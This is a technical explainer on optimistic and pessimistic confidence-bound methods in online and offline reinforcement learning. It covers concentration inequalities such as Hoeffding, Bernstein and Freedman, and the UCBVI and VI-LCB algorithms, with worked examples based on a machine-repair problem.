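# Optimism and pessimism with confidence bounds in offline and interactive reinforcement learning

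## What do optimism and pessimism mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program called the learner observes the state of an environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its goal is to find a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total reward. The learner doesn't know in advance how the environment responds, so it must estimate this from data, and an estimate from three observations is less reliable than one from three thousand. Optimism and pessimism are two ways of taking this uncertainty into account when choosing actions. Both use a confidence interval around the estimated value of each action, a range that contains the true value with high probability. An optimistic learner ranks actions by the upper ends of their intervals, and a pessimistic learner ranks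 them by the lower ends.

Theorists usually use optimism when the learner gathers its own data by acting, and pessimism when it must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out before committing to a policy. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give electronic health records and logs of human driving as examples of such datasets.

### States, actions and values

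The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, the interaction restarts after every $H$ steps. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ earns a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ specifies an action for every state at every step.

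The value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to collect from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$. The action value $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward from the same point when the learner takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A star marks the best policy and its values: $\pi^*$, $V^*$, $Q^*$. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation,

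$$Q_h^*(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^*(s'), \qquad V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a),$$

with $V_{H+1}^* = 0$ because nothing remains to be earned after the last step. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the state it leads to. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can therefore compute the best policy by starting at the last step and working backwards, a procedure called value iteration.

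Take a machine that is either good or worn, and an operator who must decide on each of three days whether to run it or repair it. Running a good machine earns 1 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns 0.4 and leaves it worn. Repair earns nothing, and the machine is good the next day. Here $S = 2$, $A = 2$ and $H = 3$, and working backwards gives these optimal action values:

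| Day | Good, run | Good, repair | Worn, run | Worn, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The entry 2.35, for instance, is the reward of 1 plus half of 1.7 plus half of 1. The best policy repairs a worn machine on days 1 and 2 but runs it on day 3, because there are no later days to benefit from a repair. So the best action can depend on the step even when the machine behaves the same way every day.

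### Estimating the model

A learner usually does not know the transition probabilities. It does know the rewards, by an assumption that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, also make, on the ground that unknown rewards add only minor technical trouble. The learner keeps a visit count $N_h(s,a)$, the number of times its data contain action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The observed frequencies then give the empirical model:

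$$\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{number of those visits that led to } s'}{N_h(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the operator's records include ten first days on which a good machine ran, and the machine stayed good on seven of them. The empirical model then estimates the probability of staying good as 0.7, while the true probability is 0.5. Even with the correct values for day 2, the estimated action value is 2.49 instead of 2.35. With only one such day on record, the estimate would be 2.7 if the machine stayed good and 2.0 if it didn't.

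Throughout, the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so the learner keeps separate counts for each step and doesn't use observations from one step to estimate another. Some papers, such as *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017), assume one set of probabilities for all steps. The learner can then pool its observations, so $K$ episodes supply $KH$ observations of one shared model instead of $K$ observations for each of $H$ models. Treating each pair of state and step as a separate state converts such a result to the step-dependent setting, with $S$ replaced by $SH$. Other papers drop the fixed horizon and shrink future rewards by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ per step. In their formulas, $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays roughly the role of $H$.

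### Two settings, two measures of success

In interactive learning, which the literature calls online reinforcement learning, the learner plays $K$ episodes. Before episode $k$ it chooses a policy $\pi^k$ from everything it saw in the previous ones. Its measure of success is the regret, the total reward it loses against the optimal policy along the way:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_K, \qquad \ell_k = V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k).$$

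Here $\ell_k$ is the expected loss in episode $k$, which starts in state $s_1^k$. Regret charges for every experiment. It also charges for experimenting too little, since a learner that settles early on a mediocre policy pays the difference in every later episode.

In offline learning the learner gets a dataset of $K$ episodes that somebody else's decisions produced, and must hand over one policy $\hat\pi$. Its measure is the suboptimality, the expected loss per episode of that policy, averaged over the distribution $\rho$ of starting states:

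$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_1 \sim \rho}\left[ V_1^*(s_1) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \right].$$

Nobody charges the offline learner for rewards lost while the data were accumulating. On the other hand, it cannot repair a gap in them.

An operator who never repairs the machine earns 2.25 on average from a good start, while the optimal policy earns 2.35. If an offline learner returns the no-repair policy, its suboptimality from that start is 0.1. An interactive learner that follows the same policy for 1,000 episodes from that start has a regret of 100. An interactive learner can also return one of its $K$ past policies at random, and the expected suboptimality of that policy equals the expected regret divided by $K$. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, this suboptimality approaches zero as $K$ increases. There is no similar conversion from offline to interactive learning, because an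 offline learner cannot collect data on good actions that its dataset lacks.

### A choice between two actions

A single decision between two actions, labeled A and B, shows how the two principles differ. Each action has a random payoff with an average between 0 and 1. In an MDP with known rewards, this payoff represents the value of the state the action leads to.

The data contain 1,000 tries of A, with an average payoff of 0.5, and two tries of B, with an average payoff of 0.7. At 99% confidence, a standard inequality that uses only the range of the payoffs gives a width of about 0.05 for A and about 1.15 for B, where width means the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The interval for A is about 0.45 to 0.55. The interval for B would extend below 0 and above 1, but payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, so the learner clips it to that range.

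| | Estimate | Bottom of interval | Top of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A (1,000 tries) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Action B (2 tries) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Choice | B | A | B |

The optimistic learner and a learner that compares only averages both pick B, while the pessimistic learner picks A. In interactive learning, B is a sensible choice because further tries narrow its interval and either confirm that B is better or send the learner back to A. In offline learning, A is the sensible choice because the learner can't try either option again, and the data support a payoff of at least 0.45 for A but no positive lower bound for B.

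Suppose B really gives an average reward of 0.3. If its observed average settles near that figure, the top of its interval falls below the top of A's after about forty tries, and an optimistic interactive learner loses about 8 units of reward by trying it. If B's average reward is really 0.7, a learner that always plays A forgoes 0.2 in every round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds, and never finds out that B is better. The potential gain from trying B is smaller when few rounds remain. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) considers a learner that starts with plenty of data on every action but one and then acts for only a few rounds. Optimism spends all of those rounds on the untried action, even if the data contain good alternatives.

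Comparing averages agrees with optimism here, but it does so by ignoring uncertainty. Chen and colleagues give an example in which this causes lasting harm offline. One action has a mean reward of 1 and another has a mean reward of 0, both with noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset contains one try of the bad action, and all the other tries are of the good one. However large the dataset grows, the bad action's observed reward exceeds the good action's average with probability at least 0.075. Subtracting the width removes the problem, because the deduction is large for an action tried only once.

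Jin and colleagues attribute this failure to what they call spurious correlation. Each average is correct in expectation, but the learner uses the same data to estimate the rewards and to choose an action, so it tends to choose one whose estimate happened to be too high. This happens most often with rarely tried actions, because their estimates are the noisiest. The problem is worse in an MDP with many steps, because the data have to cover many more combinations of state and action.

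Pessimism is not better by every standard, though. If B's reward is in fact 1, the pessimistic choice of A loses about half a unit, much the same as the loss from choosing B when its reward is 0. Sentenac and colleagues point out that in offline problems with a single state both rules are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no rule can do substantially better than either on the hardest problem of a given size. Pessimism adds a guarantee that the learner will do nearly as well as any action the data cover well enough to give it a narrow interval, whatever the poorly explored actions are worth.

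### One interval, two ends

The same recipe carries over to MDPs. The learner runs value iteration on the empirical model and shifts every action value by the width $b_h(s,a)$ of its interval:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') \pm b_h(s,a), \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a).$$

The learner clips the result to the range from 0 to $H-h+1$, the largest total reward possible over the remaining steps, and then takes the action with the highest $Q_h$. With a plus sign, the width is a bonus and the algorithm is optimistic value iteration. With a minus sign, it is a penalty and the algorithm is pessimistic value iteration. In both cases the width comes from the same inequalities and shrinks as the visit count grows, so the algorithms differ only in which end of the confidence interval they use. Jin and colleagues write that their penalty "simply flips the sign"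 of the bonus in interactive algorithms.

Adding the confidence width and subtracting it have opposite effects on behaviour. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe optimism as leaving the current data distribution and pessimism as staying within it. Offline, a bonus would steer the policy towards the actions the data cover least, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. An interactive learner that subtracted the width could get stuck on an early favourite, as described above, because an action it never takes keeps its wide interval and low rank.

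### Where the two principles come from

Optimism grew out of the study of multi-armed bandits, one-state problems in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Lai and Robbins proposed upper confidence bounds for these problems in 1985. In 2002, Kearns and Singh and, separately, Brafman and Tennenholtz brought optimism to MDPs and proved that the experience a learner needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Strehl and Littman's interval estimation method of 2005 added a bonus to estimated action values. In 2010, Jaksch and colleagues instead introduced UCRL2, which builds confidence regions around the transition probabilities and plans for the most favourable model inside them. Azar and colleagues returned to value bonuses with UCBVI, a version of the optimistic value iteration described above that pools observations across steps.

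Robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case, is an older form of pessimism, but pessimism entered the theory of offline learning late. Earlier guarantees generally required data on every policy that the learner might consider. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) explained why in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. A method that trusts plain estimates can choose any policy that it overvalues, so it needs data on all of them. They proposed choosing the policy that does best in the worst world consistent with the data. In December 2020, Jin, Yang and Wang introduced the pessimistic algorithm PEVI, with an error bound that depends only on how well the data cover the path of the optimal policy. In March 2021, Rashidinejad and colleagues measured that coverage with a single coefficient, $C^*$, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*.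 It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often the data do. Offline bounds for pessimistic methods still commonly use $C^*$ or a refinement of it.

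## How do visit counts and variance set the width of a confidence interval?

Optimistic value iteration adds the width $b_h(s,a)$ and pessimistic value iteration subtracts it, but in both cases the width has to cover the same error. The learner knows the rewards, so an estimated action value can go wrong only through the average value of the next state. For the optimal value function, the gap between the empirical and the true average is

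$$(\hat P_h - P_h)V_{h+1}^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \left(\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) - P_h(s' \mid s,a)\right) V_{h+1}^*(s').$$

In the machine example, seven of ten good machines stayed good although the true probability of staying good was one half, and this gap was 0.14. A learner doesn't know $P_h$, so it cannot compute the gap and can only work out how large it could plausibly be.

Each visit to $(s,a)$ at step $h$ supplies one random draw, the value $V_{h+1}^*(s')$ of the next state $s'$. The empirical average is the mean of $N$ such draws. The inequalities below bound the error of a mean of independent draws using $N$, the range $B$ (the distance between the lowest and highest possible values), the next-state variance $\sigma^2$ and a failure probability $\delta$ that the learner chooses. For now, assume that $N$ is fixed before any data are collected.

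### Hoeffding's inequality uses the range alone

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state Hoeffding's inequality for draws between 0 and 1 and for errors in one direction. After rescaling to range $B$ and splitting $\delta$ between the two directions, it says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\left|(\hat P_h - P_h)V_{h+1}^*\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

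The error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the width takes four times as many visits. The width grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the inverse failure probability, so going from a failure probability of 0.01 to 0.0001 widens the interval by only 37%. A learner needs valid intervals for every state, action and step at once, which means 20,000 intervals for 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. If each one has a failure probability of $\delta/20{,}000$, the union bound adds these up and shows that the chance of any interval failing is at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$, this makes each interval about 1.7 times as wide.

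The weakness of Hoeffding's inequality is that its width scales with $B$ regardless of the variance. For the same number of visits, a state whose successors all have nearly the same value gets the same width as one whose successors' values vary widely.

### Bernstein's inequality adds the variance

Bernstein's inequality replaces most of the range with the standard deviation $\sigma$. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, for a single value function and a single action,

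$$\left|(\hat P_h - P_h)V_{h+1}^*\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{2B\ln(2/\delta)}{3N}.$$

The first term has the form expected from a normal approximation. The mean of $N$ independent draws has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$, and the factor $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$ is the number of standard deviations allowed. Values in an interval of length $B$ have a standard deviation of at most $B/2$, and substituting $\sigma = B/2$ into the first term gives exactly Hoeffding's width, so using Hoeffding's inequality amounts to assuming the largest variance that the range permits.

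The second term exists because the mean of a few draws does not follow a bell curve. Bernstein's original statement bounds the probability that the mean is too high by at least $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr(\text{error} \ge \varepsilon) \le \exp\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2/2}{\sigma^2 + B\varepsilon/3}\right).$$

For small errors, $\sigma^2$ dominates the denominator, and the probability falls like the tail of a bell curve. Setting the probability equal to $\delta/2$ gives an error proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt N$. For large errors, $B\varepsilon/3$ dominates and the exponent becomes $-3N\varepsilon/(2B)$, so setting the probability equal to $\delta/2$ gives an error proportional to $B/N$. The sum of the two solutions is a valid width in every case.

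The range term is needed because a rare outcome can move the mean by more than the variance term allows. Suppose one next state is worth 20 more than all the others and occurs with probability 1/500, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.89. After ten visits at $\delta = 0.01$, the variance term is 0.92. The rare state has about a 2% chance of appearing at least once in those ten visits, and if it does, the sample mean is too high by at least 1.96. An interval built from the variance term alone would therefore fail about twice as often as $\delta$ allows. One draw of the rare state moves the mean by $B/N$, whatever the variance, which is why the range term falls as $1/N$.

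### What the widths look like in numbers

In an example state with about 20 steps to go, the next state's value lies between 0 and 20, and we assume its standard deviation is 2. At $\delta = 0.01$, $\ln(2/\delta)$ is 5.3.

| Visits | Hoeffding width | Variance term | Range term | Bernstein width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3 | 2.06 | 7.06 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

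At 10,000 visits, Bernstein's interval is four and a half times narrower than Hoeffding's, close to the limit of $B/(2\sigma) = 5$. At ten visits, it is only slightly narrower. The range term makes up more than three quarters of its width, and even with zero variance the interval would extend 7.1 on either side of the estimate. With the actual variance, an estimate of 10 would have an interval from 0.9 to 19.1, nearly the whole range. The variance and range terms are equal at about 118 visits, and below eight visits Hoeffding's interval is narrower.

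Part of this comes from the constant in the range term. Maurer and Pontil quote a sharper version, which they derive from Bennett's inequality, with half the range term. This version gives 5.6 at ten visits and 1.0 at a hundred. Even so, knowing the variance helps only once the visit count is well above $(B/\sigma)^2$, which is 100 here. Visits below that level contribute to the burn-in, the data a method needs before its leading rate begins to hold.

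### Estimating the variance from the same visits

Bernstein's inequality contains the true variance, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the observed values. Their empirical Bernstein inequality, rescaled and made two-sided, reads

$$\left|(\hat P_h - P_h)V_{h+1}^*\right| \le \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7B\ln(4/\delta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

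The constant 7/3 is the sum of 2 and 1/3. Maurer and Pontil prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by at most $B\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(N-1)}$. Multiplying this excess by the square root in the variance term gives a further error of order $1/N$ with constant 2. The range term of the sharper inequality contributes the 1/3. The logarithm grows from $\ln(2/\delta)$ to $\ln(4/\delta)$ because the inequality must now account for errors in both the mean and the variance in each direction.

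The larger constant widens the interval most at small counts. If the sample standard deviation is 2, the width is 33 at ten visits, 3.5 at a hundred and 0.10 at ten thousand. The width at ten visits exceeds the entire range. At a hundred visits, Hoeffding's width is slightly smaller, at 3.3, and the empirical version becomes narrower than Hoeffding's only at about 120 visits.

Some penalty of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the next state is worth 0 with probability 0.3 and 20 otherwise. Ten visits all miss the bad state with probability 2.8%. The sample variance is then zero, and the estimate is 20 although the true mean is 14. Because 2.8% exceeds the failure probability allowed at $\delta = 0.01$, a valid width based on the sample variance must be at least 6 here, even though that variance is zero.

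### Why bound one number instead of the whole distribution

The inequalities above concern a single number, the average next-state value. The confidence regions in UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, instead cover the full list of $S$ transition probabilities. The usual way from such a region to a value is to add up the absolute errors of all the probabilities and multiply the sum by the largest value:

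$$\left|(\hat P_h - P_h)V\right| \le B \sum_{s'} \left|\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) - P_h(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt S$ comes from summing the errors over next states. If the $S$ next states are equally likely, each estimated probability is off by about $1/\sqrt{SN}$, and $S$ such errors add up to $\sqrt{S/N}$. With 100 states and 10,000 visits, the width in the numerical example is 6.5 instead of 0.33.

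The sum accounts for a factor of $\sqrt S = 10$ in this twentyfold difference. The remaining factor of 2 is slack. The errors of the estimated probabilities sum to zero, so measuring values from the middle of their range removes this slack.

The sum assumes the worst case, in which every state with an overestimated probability is valuable and every state with an underestimated one is worthless. This could happen with a value function chosen after looking at the errors, but the optimal value function $V^*$ doesn't depend on the data, so the errors mostly cancel when weighted by $V^*$. Azar and colleagues based UCBVI on this observation. They point out that, for each action, the transition probabilities form an $S$-dimensional object, while the action value is one-dimensional.

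The regret bounds reflect the difference. UCRL2 learns in one unbroken run of $T$ steps, and Jaksch and colleagues bound its regret by the order of $DS\sqrt{AT}$. The diameter $D$ is the average number of steps the quickest policy takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. UCBVI with a Hoeffding bonus has a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for large $T = KH$, when one transition model serves all steps. A separate model for each step multiplies this by $\sqrt H$, but the bound still grows only as $\sqrt S$. UCBVI's narrower interval is valid only for $V^*$, so the learner's own estimated values need a separate argument. UCRL2 doesn't need one because its region is valid for every value function at once.

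### When the count depends on earlier outcomes

An interactive learner chooses actions based on what it has already seen, so its visit counts are not fixed in advance. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or 20 with equal probability, and the learner abandons the action as soon as it sees a 0. In half of all runs, it stops after one visit with an average of 0. Over many runs, the mean of its final averages is about 6.1, although the true average is 10. Given the final count, the draws are not independent samples from the original distribution, so none of the inequalities above applies directly.

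The standard fix is a union bound over counts. Suppose that a long list of next states is drawn independently for each state, action and step before learning begins, and that the learner reads one more entry at every visit. The learner's choices then affect only how many entries it reads. For any fixed $n$, the first $n$ entries are independent, so Bernstein's inequality holds for their mean. Applying it for every $n$ from 1 to $K$, each time with failure probability $\delta/K$, makes all $K$ bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, and therefore at whatever count the learner reaches.

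A union bound over the possible visit counts replaces $\log(2/\delta)$ with $\log(2K/\delta)$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.01$, the logarithm rises from 5.3 to 14.5, and the Bernstein width at 100 visits grows from 1.4 to 3.0. Azar and colleagues use the same union bound, with $T$ in place of $K$ because their counts run over all steps.

Freedman's inequality handles the dependence directly. It applies to a martingale, a running total whose next change is zero on average given everything that has happened so far. For one state, action and step, let the total change only when an episode visits them, by the difference between the value of the observed next state and its true average. After $k$ episodes with $N_k$ visits the total $Y_k$ equals $N_k$ times the estimation error. The second ingredient, $W_k$, adds up the variances of the changes, each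 calculated just before the change occurs. Here it equals $N_k\sigma^2$, so the visit count acts as a clock that measures accumulated variance. Freedman (1975), in *On Tail Probabilities for Martingales*, treated this sum of variances as the natural measure of time for such a process. Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, gives the statement for changes of at most $B$:

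$$\Pr\left(\text{for some } k:\ Y_k \ge t \text{ and } W_k \le w\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2/2}{w + Bt/3}\right).$$

This is Bernstein's bound with the accumulated variance in place of $N\sigma^2$, and the two are the same for a fixed number of independent draws. The proof, for $B = 1$, uses the quantity $\exp(\theta Y_k - (e^\theta - \theta - 1)W_k)$ with $\theta > 0$, which starts at 1 and never increases on average. Suppose we stop the process at the first moment when $Y_k$ reaches $t$ while $W_k$ is still at most $w$. The quantity is then at least $\exp(\theta t - (e^\theta - \theta - 1)w)$. Its average cannot exceed 1, so the probability of reaching such a moment is at most $\exp(-\theta t + (e^\theta - \theta - 1)w)$. Choosing the best $\theta$ gives a bound slightly stronger than the one above.

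The statement covers every $k$, so the learner can check the data continuously without widening the interval. However, the variance limit $w$ must be fixed in advance, while the learner needs a width that adapts to its actual count. Chen and colleagues use a version that covers $K_0$ limits, each half the previous one, with a logarithm of $\ln(2K_0/\delta)$. For 10,000 episodes, 14 halvings are enough, and the logarithm is 7.9 instead of the plain union bound's 14.5. But their version has an 8 under the square root where Bernstein's inequality has a 2, so the plain union bound still gives the narrower leading term at this size. Freedman's inequality is more useful for sums over the learner's whole history, which mix many state-action pairs under changing policies. Azar and colleagues use it to show that the sum of next-state variances along the played episodes stays close to its expected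 value.

Offline data raise a related problem. The number of visits to a state at step $h+1$ depends on where the transitions at step $h$ led, so counts at one step carry information about outcomes at another. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, break this link by splitting the episodes into two halves. One half serves only to compute a cautious count for each state and step,

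$$N^{\text{trim}} = \max\left(N^{\text{aux}} - 10\sqrt{N^{\text{aux}}\ln(HS/\delta)},\ 0\right),$$

where $N^{\text{aux}}$ is the number of visits in that half. The algorithm then draws this many transitions at random from the other half, so the outcomes it uses had no influence on how many it takes. For 100 states, 20 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, a state with 10,000 visits in the first half keeps about 6,500 transitions from the second. A state with fewer than about 1,220 keeps none. Splitting the data leaves the rate at which the error shrinks unchanged, but it is wasteful on small datasets.

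### The UCBVI bonus and the VI-LCB penalty

UCBVI has a simple bonus, $7HL/\sqrt{N}$, with $L = \ln(5SAT/\delta)$. This is Hoeffding's width with the range set to $H$ and generous constants. Its sharper bonus is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{8L\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V_{h+1})}{N}} + \frac{14HL}{3N} + \sqrt{\frac{8}{N}\sum_{s'}\hat P(s' \mid s,a)\min\left(\frac{100^2H^3S^2AL^2}{N'_{h+1}(s')},\ H^2\right)}.$$

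Here $V_{h+1}$ is the learner's optimistic value function, $N$ counts visits to $(s,a)$ over all steps, and $N'_{h+1}(s')$ counts visits to $s'$ at step $h+1$. If the transitions depend on the step, $N$ becomes $N_h(s,a)$ and $S$ becomes $SH$.

VI-LCB, the pessimistic value iteration of Li and colleagues, already uses separate counts for each step. Its penalty is

$$b_h(s,a) = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{c\,L'\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_h}(\hat V_{h+1})}{N_h(s,a)}} + \frac{c\,HL'}{N_h(s,a)},\ H\right),$$

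where $L'$ is the logarithm of $H/\delta$ times the total number of transitions in the data, and $c$ is a constant such as 16. In the discounted version of the algorithm, the penalty takes the larger of the two terms instead of their sum.

| Component | UCBVI bonus | VI-LCB penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Variance term | Factor 8 under the root | Factor 16 under the root |
| Range term | $14HL/(3N)$ | $16HL'/N$ |
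| Correction to the variance | Third term | None |
| Limit on the action value | At most $H$ | At least 0 |
| Action never tried | Value set to $H$ | Value 0 |

The first two terms are the empirical Bernstein inequality with larger constants. UCBVI needs the third because it uses the variance of the learner's values instead of the variance of $V^*$. The learner's values are upper bounds on $V^*$, but their variance can be smaller. In the first episodes, the learner may assign every next state the maximum value, which makes the variance zero even when the true values differ widely. The third term corrects for this possible underestimate, and it shrinks as the learner gathers visits to the next states. VI-LCB doesn't need it because, after the subsampling, the data behind $\hat V_{h+1}$ come from later steps than the data behind $\hat P_h$, so the inequality applies to $\hat V_{h+1}$ with its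 own variance.

The constants in the proofs are chosen for convenience, and they affect the width. Take the earlier example with range 20, standard deviation 2 and 10,000 visits, and set every logarithm to 15. Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of 0.55 and Bernstein's gives 0.13. The simple UCBVI bonus is 21, which is more than the whole range. The sharper UCBVI bonus is 0.93 when its correction is at its maximum, and the VI-LCB penalty is 0.79. Both use the variance, but at this count they are wider than the Hoeffding interval. The VI-LCB penalty becomes smaller than the Hoeffding width only after about 40,000 visits.

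Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, tightened the constants without changing the algorithm. Their simple bonus is $2HL/\sqrt N$. In the sharper bonus they reduced both factors of 8 to 4, the 14 to 7 and the $100^2$ to $84^2$. They tested the algorithm on random problems with three states, three actions and five or ten steps, over up to a million episodes, and both versions of the sharper bonus far outperformed the simple one. In these runs the correction term stayed at its maximum of $2H/\sqrt N$, which is proportional to the range, because by its formula it falls below that value only after more than 300 million visits to a next state. On RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer must learn to swim against a current, the new constants cut the regret by a factor of 1.87, although the leading term of the bonus shrank only by a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

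## Why can the same interval be added when exploring and subtracted when learning from fixed data?

A learned policy can fall short of the optimal one because the learner overestimates the policy it chose or underestimates the optimal policy. Adding the width to every action value rules out underestimating the optimal policy, and subtracting it rules out overestimating the chosen policy. The other error remains, and it is bounded by a sum of widths along the path of one policy. For an optimistic learner this is its own path, where it keeps gathering data, and for a pessimistic learner it is the optimal policy's path, which doesn't depend on what the learner does.

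### The two algorithms in parallel

UCBVI and VI-LCB are versions of the optimistic and pessimistic value iteration introduced earlier. To compare them, write $\hat P_h V(s,a)$ for the average of $V$ over next states under the empirical model, and $P_h V(s,a)$ for the same average under the true model. A bar above marks the optimistic values and a bar below the pessimistic ones:

$$\overline Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{r_h(s,a) + \hat P_h \overline V_{h+1}(s,a) + b_h(s,a),\ H\right\},$$

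$$\underline Q_h(s,a) = \max\left\{r_h(s,a) + \hat P_h \underline V_{h+1}(s,a) - b_h(s,a),\ 0\right\}.$$

UCBVI repeats the backward pass before every episode, using the counts from all earlier episodes. It keeps the previous episode's action value whenever the new one is higher, so its estimates never rise. Azar and colleagues note that the learner can save computation by repeating the pass only after enough new observations, without changing the order of the regret. VI-LCB makes a single pass over its data and returns the resulting policy.

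PEVI, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, is a template for pessimistic value iteration that works with any estimate of the next state's average value and any valid confidence width. It clips action values at 0 and $H-h+1$. VI-LCB needs no upper limit because each backward step adds a reward of at most 1 to an average of later values and then subtracts a penalty, so its action values cannot exceed $H-h+1$.

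In the machine example, the records held ten first days on which a good machine ran. The estimated value of running it was 2.49, and the true value is 2.35. With two days left, the next state's value lies between 0 and 2, so Hoeffding's width at $\delta = 0.01$ is 1.03. If the day-2 values are correct, subtracting this width gives a pessimistic value of 1.46, and adding it gives an optimistic value of 3.52, which the limit $H = 3$ reduces to 3. The true value lies between these bounds, and the two inductions below show that such bounds remain valid when the later values are also estimates.

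### Two proofs by backward induction

For optimism, the claim is that $\overline V_h \ge V_h^*$ in every state at every step. It holds after the last step, where both values are 0. Suppose that it holds at step $h+1$, and take any state and action. If the limit $H$ applies, then $\overline Q_h = H$, and no action value can be larger. Otherwise

$$\overline Q_h = r_h + \hat P_h \overline V_{h+1} + b_h \ \ge\ r_h + \hat P_h V^*_{h+1} + b_h \ =\ Q^*_h + (\hat P_h - P_h)V^*_{h+1} + b_h \ \ge\ Q^*_h.$$

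The first inequality replaces $\overline V_{h+1}$ with the smaller $V^*_{h+1}$ inside a weighted average. The equality uses the Bellman equation for $Q^*_h$. The last inequality holds whenever the width covers the estimation error for $V^*_{h+1}$. Every optimistic action value is then at least the true optimal one, so the largest is at least $V^*_h$, which completes the step. Keeping the previous episode's lower value preserves the bound, because that value was also at least $Q^*_h$.

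For pessimism, the claim is that $\underline V_h \le V_h^{\hat\pi}$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the algorithm returns. Suppose again that it holds at step $h+1$. If the limit 0 applies, the claim holds because rewards are never negative. Otherwise

$$\underline Q_h = r_h + P_h \underline V_{h+1} + (\hat P_h - P_h)\underline V_{h+1} - b_h \ \le\ r_h + P_h \underline V_{h+1} \ \le\ r_h + P_h V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1} = Q_h^{\hat\pi}.$$

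The first inequality holds if the width covers the estimation error for $\underline V_{h+1}$, and the second uses the assumption about step $h+1$. The policy $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest pessimistic value, so $\underline V_h(s) = \underline Q_h(s,\hat\pi_h(s)) \le Q_h^{\hat\pi}(s,\hat\pi_h(s)) = V_h^{\hat\pi}(s)$.

In the proofs, an optimistic value must be at least the value of the best policy, while a pessimistic value must be at most the value of the policy the learner will run. Proving only that $\underline V \le V^*$ would be easier but useless, because the learner could still return a policy worth far less than its estimate.

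Because the targets differ, the width must also cover different errors. For optimism, it only has to cover the error for the fixed function $V^*$, but for pessimism it must cover the error for $\underline V$, which the learner computed from the same dataset. VI-LCB subsamples the data to make this possible.

If the learner runs both algorithms on one dataset and both sets of widths are valid, the optimal policy is worth at most $\overline V_1$ and the policy returned by the pessimistic algorithm is worth at least $\underline V_1$. The difference $\overline V_1 - \underline V_1$ therefore bounds the returned policy's suboptimality, and the learner can compute it without knowing the optimal policy.

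### Keeping the update monotone with a Bernstein width

The first inequality in the optimistic proof treats $b_h$ as a constant. This is correct for a Hoeffding width, which depends only on the count. A Bernstein width also depends on the variance of the learner's next-state values, so raising those values can lower the width.

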